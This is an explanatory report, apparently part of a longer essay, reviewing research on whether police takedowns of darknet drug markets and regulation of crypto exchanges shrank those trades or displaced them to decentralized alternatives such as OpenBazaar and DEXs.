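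Users had to install a program, which found listings through a distributed hash table, much as BitTorrent finds peers. Other users' computers kept copies of a shop's listings for about a week after its owner went offline. Buyers could pay a seller directly or use multisignature escrow. The developers' company, OB1, ran the default search engine and left out illegal goods, but users could add other search engines that included those goods.

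Arps and Christin (2020), in *Open Market or Ghost Town?*, measured how much people used OpenBazaar. From June 2018 to September 2019, their software repeatedly connected to the network and recorded every user, listing and review it could find. It found 6,651 participants, but only about 80 on a typical day, and more than half never appeared on a second day. Of the 1,421 people who listed something for sale, 167 had a documented sale.

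Sales estimated from the reviews totaled about $217,000, but 60 percent of that came from one vendor whose reviews looked fake, including three for a kilogram of cocaine priced at more than $36,000. OpenBazaar had no central operator who could ban the vendor. Excluding that vendor, the total was about $86,000. Silk Road 2.0 had sold that much in less than ten hours, based on Ladegaard's estimate of $215,000 a day.

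OpenBazaar's buyers didn't have to leave reviews, so its real sales were higher than its recorded sales. Even if only one sale in ten got a review, the total would have been about four days' trade on Silk Road 2.0. Drugs made up more than three quarters of the recorded sales by value, despite the filtered search engine, so there was some demand for an illegal market without an operator.

Decentralization did not make these users safer. The default settings exposed a user's internet address to the rest of the network, and hiding it took an extra step. Of the 980 participants who used Tor at some point, 173 had also connected without it, revealing an address.

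OpenBazaar is an imperfect test of whether drug dealers want a decentralized market, because its developers wanted to attract ordinary shoppers and discouraged drug sales. Arps and Christin suggest it may also have been too hard to learn, or people may have had little use for a decentralized market. Central markets were still easy to find, and the leading ones were making hundreds of millions of dollars a year by 2017, even though police kept closing them and operators kept stealing the money.

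In CoinDesk's *OpenBazaar Co-Founder Explains Why Web 3's Answer to eBay Folded Its Tents* (2021), Brian Hoffman, who led OpenBazaar, said he thought the biggest problem was that people had begun to treat bitcoin as an investment instead of spending it. He also called the program clunky and unreliable. Its original search engine was fully decentralized but so slow that the team replaced it.

In January 2021 OB1 announced that it would stop supporting the search engine, website and payment software, having spent almost all of the $9.25 million it had raised. The code remained public, so anyone could continue developing it. OB1 had never charged its users a fee, which Hoffman said made it hard to make a profit or attract more investment. The operator of an ordinary darknet market can easily collect a commission because it handles every escrow payment.

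## What takedowns did to darknet trade

Darknet buyers leave public reviews, so researchers can estimate sales before and after a police operation, which is rarely possible for drug dealing on the street. Police have mainly tried seizing several markets at once, secretly running one, and arresting individual sellers.

### Operation Onymous

On 5 November 2014, police in the US and 16 European countries launched Operation Onymous. They arrested 17 people and seized Silk Road 2.0, Cloud-Nine and a market called Hydra, which was not the Russian-language Hydra Market. Agora and Evolution, two of the three largest markets, stayed open.

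*Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) studied these five markets using pages that an independent researcher had saved between January 2014 and March 2015. The pages covered 7,280 sellers. The paper used the number of reviews as a stand-in for sales and compared each listing's price with its price a week earlier.

Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on Agora and Evolution, and fewer new sellers registered there. This diffusion of benefits was brief, and sales began to recover in the first week of January 2015. They soon reached about twice their level before the operation. By March, the number of active sellers was almost back to its October peak, although three of the five markets were gone.

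Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that prices hardly changed. Some economists expect enforcement to work like a tax, because sellers charge more to make up for the extra risk and customers then buy less. For example, a seller who makes 100 sales a month and thinks a crackdown has added $500 a month to the expected cost of arrest would need to charge $5 more per sale. The remaining sellers may have kept their prices steady because they didn't feel at greater risk or were afraid of losing customers. They could also have shipped less than they advertised, which would raise the real price without changing the listed one.

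*From Darknets to Light*, another study of the November 2014 operation, found that prices at two surviving markets fell and transactions per seller rose, which would make sense if fewer sellers were sharing the customers. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also found signs that buyers were buying from fewer sellers, perhaps the ones they trusted most.

The doubling of sales looks like a hydra effect in the strong sense, but sales had been growing for most of 2014, and there was no unaffected group of markets to show how much they would have grown anyway. The saved pages were also incomplete, so the size of the rebound is uncertain. Publicity about the operation might have been expected to attract more new sellers, but new registrations were lower than before. However, *Lost in the Dream* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) reports that an earlier study by Ladegaard linked media coverage of both Silk Road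 closures to higher sales.

A broader count shows that police were not the only threat to the trade. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* used almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets from October 2013 to November 2015. The number of sellers fell by 627 after Onymous, an operation by 17 countries, and by 910 after Evolution closed in an exit scam the following March. The comparison is a little unfair to the police because Evolution had grown much larger by the time it closed. It had about 72 percent of all the reviews in Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's data after the rebound.

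The number of markets recovered more slowly than sales. Ladegaard counted 19 markets in late October 2014 and 12 after the operation. The count took until the following spring to recover, when it reached 22, and it peaked at 25 in March 2016. Buyers and sellers could resume trading before anyone replaced the seized sites because Agora and Evolution had room for them.

### Did the sellers move?

Two studies of Onymous seem to disagree about whether sellers moved to other markets. Ladegaard found more than half of Silk Road 2.0's recent vendors on Agora after the seizure. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that hardly any sellers from the seized markets had moved to Agora or Evolution.

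The difference is probably that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni separated sellers who already had a shop on a surviving market from those who did not. The table shows how many sellers from each group were active on Agora or Evolution after the operation.

| Where they had sold before | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on seized markets | 6% | 8% |
| Only on surviving markets | 75% | 81% |
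| On both | 86% | 89% |

Sellers who had used both kinds of market usually kept selling. They already sold on several sites, so they still had another shop when one closed. Ladegaard's count would include these sellers, many of whom did not need to move.

The 6 percent figure does not mean the other 94 percent stopped selling drugs. Some may have changed their names, moved to a smaller market or gone back to selling in person. Others would have quit anyway, because most darknet sellers' accounts do not last long. But few sellers who depended on the seized markets openly took their reputations to the two obvious alternatives.

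Relocation was easier to see after the first Silk Road closed in October 2013. Within six weeks, the number of sellers doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep, two rival markets. Soska and Christin found that Black Market Reloaded absorbed a large part of Silk Road's sales. They also found that Operation Onymous significantly reduced total sales, but the Evolution and Agora markets were growing quickly again within a few weeks. They called the effect of takedowns "mixed at best". According to van Wegberg and Verburgh, their data showed total trade rising after both Silk Road closures.

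Enforcement also seems to have made later moves easier. Ouellet and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Ladegaard found that, after a major disruption, seller verification systems spread across markets and more directories of active markets appeared.

Ouellet and colleagues found that the later seizure of DarkMarket did little to change the routes that sellers of stolen data took between markets. But their software failed to copy all of DarkMarket's pages in the three weeks before the seizure, so they may have missed some of the sellers' last moves. The results may also not apply to drug sellers, who have to ship a physical product.

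### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 American and Dutch police tried to exploit users' tendency to move to another market when one closes. The FBI took AlphaBay, the largest market, offline in early July without saying it was responsible. Many of its users went to Hansa, which Dutch police were already secretly running. The police had turned off the encryption of private messages, so they could read details such as buyers' street addresses. On 20 July they closed Hansa and revealed that they had been in control.

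The operation did not reduce total trade for long. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* (Dittus, 2017) reports Oxford Internet Institute estimates of sales, based on buyers' reviews. Total sales dropped when AlphaBay closed, and Hansa's more than doubled the following week. Total sales returned to their previous level in less than a month. But the paper's chart ends in July, less than two weeks after the police revealed what they had done at Hansa.

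Sellers' behavior changed in ways that total sales would not show. Van Wegberg and Verburgh, who worked with the Dutch research organization TNO, collected data from the forum of Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. New registrations on the forum rose from about 20 a day before July to more than 60, and on some days reached 180.

They then traced the history of the 220 vendors who had joined in July and August. Darknet vendors prove their identity mainly with a username and a PGP key, an encryption key that customers can also use to check who signed a message. Grams, a search engine for darknet markets, could find other accounts with the same name or key.

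Half of the new vendors had previously sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, 8 percent had sold on both, and 2 percent only on Hansa. The other 40 percent had no history that Grams could find. (The paper's text gives 40 percent for AlphaBay, but its chart and its count of 131 vendors with a known past both imply 50 percent.)

Of those 131 vendors, 66 percent kept both their name and their key. Another 20 percent changed only their key, 8 percent changed only their name, and 6 percent changed both but still left a trace. For example, a few vendors who tried to start over registered a new key with their old email address.

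Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of the vendors with no history were old sellers who had started over more successfully. After Hansa closed, the number of apparently new vendors kept rising, while the number of vendors recognizably from Hansa stopped growing. A seller who starts over loses the reviews that persuaded strangers to send money, so the police may have seriously hurt even those who kept selling. This interpretation also fits Chua (2021), which found that the covert Hansa stage eroded trust while AlphaBay's closure did not.

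But some people with no history on the darknet are simply new to it. The paper does not compare the 40 percent with the share of newcomers in an ordinary month, so it is hard to say how many of them were old sellers with new identities. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so we would expect fewer people to arrive from it even if its users had reacted in the same way.

In August 2017, *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, reported that 54 percent of 117 vendors with a known past had taken no evasive measures. A later version put the figure at 66 percent of 131. The 14 extra vendors cannot account for the whole increase, so the team must have reclassified some of the original ones. That makes the percentages less reliable, although both versions found that most traceable vendors did nothing to hide who they were.

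### Arresting a seller

A fall in sales is better evidence of deterrence after a seller's arrest than after a market seizure, because everyone else can continue selling on the same site. When a market is seized, sellers may stop because they are scared or because their shops no longer exist.

*Shedding Light on the Dark*, by Chan, He and colleagues, studied the arrest of Jeremy Donagal, who sold counterfeit Xanax and other drugs on Silk Road 2.0 as "Xanax King". His nine-person team made about 60 sales a week, only 0.3 percent of the site's total. After arresting him in May 2014, police used his account to send drugs to buyers under surveillance, and then arrested almost 60 more people. The news became public in early June.

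Chan and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare Silk Road 2.0 with Agora and Evolution from April to October 2014. This method assumes that, without the arrest, sales on all three sites would have grown at the same rate. For example, if average sales per seller fell from 100 to 90 on Silk Road 2.0 but rose from 100 to 150 on the other sites, the estimated effect of the arrest would be a 40 percent reduction, from 150 to 90, rather than the 10 percent fall seen on Silk Road 2.0 alone.

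News of the arrests reduced the average seller's transactions by 39 percent and the number of remaining sellers by 56 percent, according to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web*, a summary of the published results. An earlier version of the paper gave slightly different figures and found that the effect grew over time, with no recovery after 20 weeks. Sellers outside the US also cut back, although American police had less power to arrest them.

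Small sellers reacted most strongly to the arrests. Their profits were lower, so continuing was less likely to be worth the risk. Newer sellers also reacted more than established ones, who had spent longer building a reputation. The published version, *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024), adds that the arrests deterred sellers of dangerous drugs more than others.

The team looked for signs that the missing sellers had moved to Agora or Evolution. The number of new sellers on those sites did not jump after the news, and few of them had names from Silk Road 2.0. But this test would miss a seller who already had a shop on Agora and began to sell more there, and the Onymous data suggest that many sellers had shops on more than one market. It would also miss anyone who moved to a smaller site or chose a new name.

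There are other reasons to doubt that total trade fell nearly as much. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni's count of reviews across five markets kept rising for five months after the news of Donagal's arrest, until Onymous. The FBI estimated that sales on Silk Road 2.0 were still at least $8 million a month in September 2014. The arrest could have driven many small sellers off the site while other sellers and markets continued to grow. Anything else that made Silk Road 2.0 less attractive than its rivals that summer could also have inflated the estimated effect of the arrest.

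Dutch police kept HollandOnline's arrest quiet for three months, and rival sellers took over more than half of his business. Donagal's arrest, by contrast, was publicized, which gave other sellers a reason to worry that police could identify them too. Two cases can't prove that publicity explains the different outcomes.

### Opioids in 2019

*Impact of darknet market seizures on fentanyl and opioid availability* (2021), by Roderic Broadhurst and colleagues, examined how seizures, voluntary closures and exit scams affected opioid sales, and found more than a temporary fall in sales. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability* says the data came from 12 large markets throughout 2019. The Area News put the number of markets at eight and reported that the team identified more than 4,100 opioid vendors.

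Closures made opioids harder to find, especially fentanyl, and raised their prices. Seizures had the clearest effect. Some vendors moved to other markets, while others replaced fentanyl with a different opioid or another kind of drug. Most of these effects were short-lived.

The price increase is surprising because prices stayed flat after Onymous. One possible reason for the difference is that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni averaged price changes across all kinds of listings, which could have hidden an increase for one unusually risky drug. Fentanyl sellers may also be easier to scare, as the published version of Chan and colleagues' study suggests.

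The switch away from fentanyl matters even if the same vendors made just as many sales. Fentanyl is so potent that a small error in dose can kill, so replacing it with a weaker drug could save lives. Criminologists would call this benign displacement, and its benefit is one that total revenue doesn't measure.

### Sales over the longer term

Annual revenue can show whether repeated closures have shrunk the trade, but the available estimates do not form a continuous series.

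| Period | Estimated sales | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to October 2013 | $200 million in total, or nearly $80 million a year | Silk Road |
| September 2014 | At least $8 million a month | Silk Road 2.0 |
| 2018 | $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year | Bitcoin payments to darknet markets |
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | Darknet markets of all kinds |

The first figure is an FBI estimate that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni cite, and the 2018 figure comes from a Reuters report that Chan and colleagues cite. Searchlight Cyber (2024), a security company, gives the 2023 figure and describes it as a recovery after Hydra Market closed the year before.

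The table exaggerates the growth of the whole trade because the first two estimates cover one market each, while the later totals also include stolen data, counterfeit money and other goods. Still, the gap between 2014 and 2023 is so large that the trade probably did not shrink. Police seized a leading market in 2013, 2014, 2017 and 2022, but total revenue was far higher at the end of that period than at the beginning.

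This is good evidence that takedowns did not stop the trade from growing, but not that they caused the growth. Many more people owned cryptocurrency in 2023 than in 2013, which alone would have made darknet markets accessible to more customers. Revenue might have been even higher without the takedowns.

The most recent closures are even harder to judge. Archetyp had over 17,000 listings when police took it offline in June 2025, according to Fares, and BlackOps later advertised more than three times as many. But listings are a poor guide to sales, so a useful study of Archetyp would need sales estimates for both Archetyp and the markets its vendors joined.

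### Why revenue estimates need care

Many recent revenue figures come from companies that analyze blockchains, the public records of cryptocurrency payments. Bitcoin's blockchain shows the amount of every payment and the addresses involved, but not who owns the addresses. Analysts work out which addresses belong to a market, for instance by making a test purchase and tracing the payment, then add up the payments to those addresses to estimate the market's revenue.

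The total will be too low if the analyst misses some of the addresses, and too high if it includes addresses that belong to another business. Analysts may also find more addresses years later and raise their earlier estimates. Comparing an early estimate for one year with a revised estimate for another could therefore show growth or decline that never happened.

Counting payments to a market can overstate or understate its sales. If a buyer deposits $500, spends $200 and withdraws the rest, counting the deposit would overstate sales by $300. But if a buyer meets a vendor on the market and then pays them directly, the market's addresses won't show the sale.

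Converting the payments into dollars is another problem because cryptocurrency prices change quickly. Suppose a buyer paid 1 bitcoin for $100 worth of cannabis, and the price of bitcoin later rose to $1,000. Valuing the payment at the later price would make the sale look ten times larger. Even US authorities sharply reduced an earlier estimate of Silk Road's sales, to $200 million.

Outsiders often can't check these estimates because blockchain analysis companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods and lists of addresses private. The companies also sell to police and banks, so they have an interest in showing that there is a lot of crime to trace. Their numbers may still be right, but estimates based on reviews provide a useful check. Reviews have different weaknesses. For example, Dittus warned that buyers often post them days or weeks after a sale, so trade can appear to fall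 just before a market closes.

Enforcement can also change how much of the trade the estimates capture. Some markets accept Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who is paying whom and how much. If police close a bitcoin market and its sellers move to one that accepts only Monero, an estimate based on bitcoin payments will show revenue falling even if those sellers sell as much as before.

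## Whether action against crypto exchanges fed decentralized ones

Darknet vendors who want to spend their earnings in ordinary shops usually have to move the money through a cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges also serve millions of people who have nothing to do with drugs, and many governments license them. Exchanges are a good test of the hydra claim because their customers, unlike Silk Road's, have a decentralized alternative that already handles billions of dollars a day.

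### What a centralized exchange does

A centralized exchange (CEX) is a company that matches customers' cryptocurrency trades. *The Adoption of Blockchain-based Decentralized Exchanges* (2021) describes it as a trusted intermediary that stores both customers' coins and their ordinary money. To buy bitcoin, a customer sends dollars to the company and posts an order at a certain price. The company's computers match this order with someone else's order to sell, typically within milliseconds, and update the company's own records. The blockchain is used only when customers move coins into or out of the exchange.

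A centralized exchange needs bank accounts, staff and a website, so a government can require it to get a license, fine it, arrest its managers or tell banks to stop dealing with it. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) points out that inspecting exchanges is much more feasible than policing anonymous traders. Even so, five exchanges licensed in New York accounted for only 0.8 percent of reported trading. Their true share was probably larger, because unregulated exchanges reported volumes inflated by wash trading, in which traders buy from themselves to fake activity. If a crackdown stops wash trading, reported volume can therefore fall even if no real traders leave.

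### Trading against a pool

A decentralized exchange (DEX) is a program on a blockchain through which users trade without handing their funds to a company. On most DEXs, users called liquidity providers put pairs of coins into a shared pool, and other users trade with the pool at a price set by a formula called an automated market maker. *Trading in the DeFi era*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, explains that most DEXs don't match buyers with sellers because recording every order on a blockchain would be very expensive.

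The best-known formula is x × y = k, where x and y are the amounts of the two coins in the pool. Ignoring fees, k must stay the same after every trade. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 200,000 dollar stablecoins, tokens designed to be worth $1 each. Then k is 20 million, and the price for a tiny purchase of ether is 200,000 ÷ 100 = $2,000 per ether.

If a trader buys 10 ether, 90 remain. The pool must now hold 20,000,000 ÷ 90 = 222,222 stablecoins, so the trader pays 22,222, or about $2,222 per ether. The price for the next small purchase is 222,222 ÷ 90, or about $2,469. If ether still costs $2,000 elsewhere, someone can profit by buying it there and selling it to the pool, which pushes the pool's price back down.

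The same purchase from a pool 100 times larger would cost about $2,002 per ether. Traders therefore get better prices from large pools, and liquidity providers earn more fees where there are more traders.

### China's 2017 ban

In September 2017, China banned initial coin offerings (public sales of new tokens) and stopped exchanges from trading cryptocurrency for yuan. Xinhua (2018) reported the central bank's claim that 88 exchanges had left the market and that the yuan's share of bitcoin trading had fallen from a peak of over 90 percent to under 1 percent.

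Most of that fall happened before the ban. According to Rhodium Group's *Decoding Cryptocurrency in China*, the central bank began inspecting the three big Chinese exchanges in January 2017, and by February their share of world trading had dropped from 98 percent to below 20 percent. Some of the lost trading had little substance, because bots had traded back and forth on the exchanges, which had charged no fees. The yuan's share was still only about 20 percent in May and June, so that is roughly what the September ban eliminated.

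BIS's *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018) describes a massive shift in trading toward other Asian currencies around the end of January 2017, when China hinted at strict rules. The major Chinese exchanges stayed centralized when they moved overseas after the ban. Caixin Global's *China's Central Bank Warns of New Crypto Risks* (2018) reported that they went mostly to Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong.

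Some of the trade that stayed in China became more dispersed. South China Morning Post's *China’s bitcoin crackdown raises cryptocurrency demand as they move to peer-to-peer platforms* reported that the number of platforms for direct deals between buyers and sellers rose from 4 to 21. On one of them, LocalBitcoins, weekly trade in yuan rose by more than 250 percent. But bitcoin's price more than doubled that autumn, so the value of trade would have doubled even if the number of coins traded had stayed the same. LocalBitcoins was also a company with its own website, and it shut down in 2023.

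In an event study, the BIS compared cryptocurrency markets just before and after 151 regulatory news events in more than one country, from 2015 to mid-2018. Bitcoin's price fell by about 3 percent on average in the 24 hours around unfavorable news. News of bans and of treatment under securities law had the largest effects. News of tougher regulation also reduced the number of transactions and active addresses on several blockchains. The BIS attributed this partly to the fact that people relied on regulated companies to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Moving to a foreign exchange could require a foreign bank account, which helps explain why bitcoin sometimes cost over 50 percent more in South Korea than in the US.

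*The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Werbach and Feinstein, 2021) found almost no movement between exchanges after regulatory announcements around the world. The study tested many kinds of measures, including licensing rules and enforcement against fraud. Its results suggest that ordinary regulation rarely drives traders away, but an outright ban like China's still could.

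### dYdX and the 2021 ban

On 24 September 2021, China declared all cryptocurrency business illegal and barred overseas exchanges from serving people on the mainland. Two days later, dYdX, a decentralized exchange, overtook the American company Coinbase in daily trading volume for the first time. FXStreet (2021) reported 24-hour totals of $4.3 billion for dYdX and $3.7 billion for Coinbase, and linked dYdX's growth to the threat from Chinese regulation.

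Investors seem to have expected Chinese traders to move to DEXs. The token of Huobi, a centralized exchange with many Chinese customers, lost 39 percent of its value in a week, according to K33's *Asia-focused exchanges’ tokens plummeting in the wake of China ban* (2021), while investors turned to tokens linked to DEXs. Token prices don't show whether the traders actually moved.

Token rewards explain the timing better. dYdX was giving users tokens in 28-day rounds, based on the fees they paid and the size of their open positions. One round was about to end, and Delphi Digital's *PBOC Signals Support, dYdX Flips Coinbase* (2021) says the spike probably came from traders gaming the rewards. If $1,000 in fees earns $1,200 worth of tokens, for example, it pays to trade as much as possible, even if the trades themselves make no money.

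The previous round is a rough comparison because it ended on 31 August, more than three weeks before the ban. CoinGape's *dYdX 24-Hours Transaction Volumes Surges Above Coinbase’s, But Here’s the Catch* cites the journalist Colin Wu, who said that volume had fallen by 90 percent within a week of that date. Volume had therefore already swung sharply around the end of a round without any news from Beijing.

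The comparison with Coinbase was also misleading. dYdX offered perpetual swaps, which are contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a coin's price without owning it. Traders can use borrowed money to make these bets much larger than their deposits. Coinbase offered only spot trading, in which people buy the actual coins. According to BloombergQuint's *DeFi Upstart dYdX Briefly Overtook Coinbase in Crypto Trading*, dYdX had only 5,000 to 10,000 weekly users, mostly large investors, while Coinbase had more than 68 million registered ones. dYdX also wasn't fully decentralized, because the company behind it ran the computers that matched orders.

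Some Chinese traders may still have moved to dYdX that weekend. But the trading totals don't separate them from people trading to earn rewards, so the episode is very weak evidence of displacement.

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, estimated that China's transaction volume fell by 31 percent in the year from July 2021 (Blockhead, 2022), while that of Eastern Asia as a whole grew by 4 percent. Chainalysis relies heavily on web traffic to assign transactions to countries, so a trader who began using a VPN could disappear from China's total without trading any less.

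There is little sign that the remaining activity became more decentralized. In the year before the ban, 49 percent of the cryptocurrency value that China received went to decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning trading and lending programs on blockchains, according to Forkast. In the following year, DeFi accounted for 28 percent of transaction volume in Eastern Asia, according to Blockchain.News' *Eastern Asia’s Crypto Market Growth Halts, China's Crypto Transaction Volume Drops*. The first figure covers China and the second the whole region, so they don't prove that DeFi use fell in China, but they don't show a surge either.

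Many Chinese traders continued to use a foreign centralized exchange. The Block's *China still Binance's biggest market with $90 billion in monthly volume* (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, says that users in China traded $90 billion on Binance in May 2023, mostly in futures. This was about 13 percent of the exchange's total volume. Binance had about 900,000 active users in China. After China blocked its website in 2017, the exchange had directed users there through other sites with Chinese domain names. A Binance spokesperson told the Journal that people in China could not access Binance.com.

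### BitMEX and Binance

American authorities have mostly tried to make exchanges follow the law instead of banning them. BitMEX invented the crypto version of the perpetual swap in 2016. In October 2020, prosecutors charged its founders with failing to prevent money laundering, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued the company for operating without registration. BitMEX stayed open, began checking customers' identities and agreed to pay $100 million in 2021.

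Traders who wanted to leave BitMEX could find perpetual swaps at other centralized exchanges, including Binance. The decentralized exchange dYdX offered them too, but BloombergQuint reported that its volume was only about $100,000 a day in March 2021, five months after the charges. It began to grow substantially that August, when its token rewards started.

In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to violating American money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and stepped down as chief executive. But the settlement let Binance keep operating under outside monitors, so its customers didn't have to leave.

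Binance is still the largest exchange, with 42.7 percent of spot trading among the ten largest centralized exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, up from 38.7 percent in the previous quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Binance’s Q3 Spot Market Share Rose to 42.7%, CoinGecko Says* (2026). The settlement changed how a central operator behaved without removing it from the market, as one would hope when the operator has a lot to lose.

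### How much trading happens on DEXs

Reports on DEX growth often confuse the ratio of DEX to centralized exchange trading with the DEX share of all trading. If DEXs trade $25 billion and centralized exchanges $100 billion, the ratio is 25 percent, but the share is 20 percent (25 ÷ 125). The Block's *DEXs capture record 24% of spot crypto trading as CEX volumes sink* (2026) gives a ratio of 24 percent for July 2026, which its headline presents as a share. The share was about 19 percent.

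The table uses figures from the data company CoinGecko. Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Trading* reported those for 2021 to 2025, and CryptoPotato's *Pump and Uniswap Dominate 2026 Token Listings, Accounting for 83.6% of the Total* reported those for 2026. The last column is calculated from the ratios.

| Month | DEX spot volume relative to CEX volume | DEX share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
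| January 2022 | 14.6% | 12.7% |
| September 2022 | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| March 2024 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| November 2025 | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| September 2026 | 24.9% | 19.9% |

The share more than tripled over the period, but it did not rise steadily after enforcement actions. It was higher in January 2022, four months after China's second ban, than a year earlier, but it had lost that gain by September. Two months after the Binance settlement it was 6.9 percent, according to Crowdfund Insider. ForkLog's *DEX Share in Spot Trading Surges to 21%* notes that the ratio's return to 10 percent in March 2024 came amid tighter American regulation. Crypto prices were also booming that spring, so the timing alone doesn't establish a cause.

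CoinGecko put the DEX share for January 2026 at 13.6 percent in one report and at 16 percent in a later one, so a small difference between two reports may reflect a different selection of exchanges.

DEXs can gain market share without growing. Their volume reached a record $419.76 billion in October 2025, according to CryptoPotato's *DEXs Hit All-Time High of $419 Billion Volume Despite Market Corrections*. EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026) gives $279 billion for September 2026, about a third less. The DEX share held up because trading on centralized exchanges had also fallen.

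DEXs have also grown relative to centralized exchanges in perpetual swaps, the kind of trading the BitMEX case concerned. Their volume rose from 2.1 percent of the centralized exchanges' volume in January 2023 to 11.7 percent in November 2025, but this growth came years after the charges.

### Other reasons people use DEXs

The first boom in DEX trading began in the summer of 2020, before the BitMEX charges, and can be explained without a crackdown. A lending program called Compound had started paying its users in a new token, and other programs copied it. People could deposit coins in a pool, collect the rewards and sell them on a DEX. Uniswap, the best-known DEX, introduced its own token that September.

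The large centralized exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, owing customers billions of dollars that it did not have, which gave people another reason to avoid centralized exchanges. A revised version of *On The Quality Of Cryptocurrency Markets* (2021) found that the centralized exchanges Binance and Kraken lost trading volume relative to Uniswap over the next two months. This could have happened without anyone switching, for example if nervous customers of centralized exchanges stopped trading. CoinGecko's broader ratio showed no immediate effect.

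If FTX's failure did move some customers to decentralized exchanges, they left because they feared losing their money to a centralized one, much as darknet buyers fear an exit scam, and not because of enforcement. Stricter regulation might have kept them on centralized exchanges by making their deposits safer.

Cost also affects whether people trade on a DEX. A user usually pays a percentage of the trade to the liquidity providers and a separate fee to the blockchain. A $20 blockchain fee is trivial on a $100,000 trade but makes a $50 trade pointless. Newer blockchains such as Solana cut that fee to a few cents or less, which made small trades worthwhile even for people who didn't fear regulators.

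Many tokens are also available only on DEXs, because anyone can create a token and a pool for it, while a centralized exchange chooses what to list. In 2026 the 11 largest DEXs listed more than 23.1 million new tokens, according to CryptoPotato, or nearly 5,000 for every one listed by the 11 largest centralized exchanges. Many of the most heavily traded have been memecoins, tokens based on jokes or celebrities. A craze for them on Solana helped push monthly DEX volume to $413.75 billion in January 2025, according to ForkLog.

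A centralized exchange helped cause one of the biggest increases in the DEX ratio. In May 2025 Binance launched Binance Alpha, a service that sent many of its customers' orders to PancakeSwap, a DEX. CoinGecko attributes much of that year's jump to this service. These traders reached the decentralized exchange through Binance, so they had not fled a centralized one.

Monero is a better example of enforcement changing how people trade. Many exchanges stopped offering this privacy-focused currency under pressure from regulators. *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025) reports that this pushed users toward DEXs and platforms for direct deals between users. When two popular centralized platforms for such deals, LocalBitcoins and LocalMonero, also closed, new ones such as Haveno and BasicSwapDEX appeared, with designs that gave any one operator less control. This fits the hydra claim, at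 least in how platforms are structured, but it happened in a niche where ordinary exchanges had become hard to use. The appearance of new platforms also doesn't show whether people traded as much Monero as before.

### What is still centralized

A decentralized exchange (DEX) cannot accept a bank transfer, so someone who wants to buy tokens with a salary usually has to start at a centralized exchange or payment company and return there before spending the proceeds. In June 2021, China's central bank tried to block this route by telling banks and payment companies to identify the accounts of exchanges and over-the-counter dealers and cut off their payments (People's Bank of China, *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*).

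Stablecoins create another choke point. Circle and Tether, the companies that issue the two largest, can freeze their tokens at any blockchain address. If one of them froze the stablecoins in the example pool above, nobody, including the liquidity providers, could withdraw them, and the pool would stop working as a market even though the DEX's program had not changed.

Most people also reach a DEX through a website that a company runs. In July 2021 Uniswap Labs, the company behind Uniswap, removed about 100 tokens from its site, including some that tracked stock prices. The pools for those tokens kept working for anyone with the right software, but a casual user who couldn't find a token on the site might have assumed it was gone.

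Trading and liquidity provision are also concentrated. In early 2021, Uniswap had about half of all DEX trading and SushiSwap another 20 percent, according to *The Adoption of Blockchain-based Decentralized Exchanges*. A later version of Uniswap let liquidity providers choose a price range for their deposits, and they earn more if they keep adjusting the range as the price moves. *Decentralised dealers*, a BIS working paper by Aquilina, Foley and colleagues, found that a small group of sophisticated participants provided most of the liquidity on Uniswap and made much higher profits than the rest. If those participants are trading firms with offices and bank accounts, regulators could pressure them too. Others could replace them, but traders would get worse prices until then.

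Somebody also has to decide when to change the software or its fees. BIS's *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021) argues that this need makes some centralization inevitable. Many DEXs let holders of their token vote on such decisions, so a few large holders can have as much power as a company's main shareholders. However, nobody can alter the code that runs the basic Uniswap pools, so a vote could not make them check users' identities.

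### How regulators have treated DEXs

In November 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought the first American case against a decentralized exchange. It accused EtherDelta's founder, Zachary Coburn, of running an unregistered securities exchange. Users traded through a program on the Ethereum blockchain, but Coburn had written it and his website displayed the orders. He paid about $388,000 without admitting or denying the charge.

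The founders of bZx, a trading program, handed control of it to a group of token holders, later named Ooki DAO, so that regulators would have nobody to charge. According to the CFTC, they told their community that this would make the program "enforcement-proof". The CFTC fined the founders $250,000 in 2022 and sued the group itself, serving the lawsuit through its online forum and help chat. Nobody defended the group in court, and in June 2023 a judge imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the website offline. The case is unusually direct evidence that fear of regulators can motivate people to decentralize, and that doing so may not protect them.

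Regulators were more lenient with Uniswap Labs. In 2024 the company paid a $175,000 penalty to the CFTC for offering leveraged tokens through its website, and the SEC warned the company that it might sue. The SEC closed its investigation in February 2025 without bringing a case. Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, had been under US Treasury sanctions since 2022. The Treasury lifted them in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that the department could not sanction code that nobody owned or controlled.

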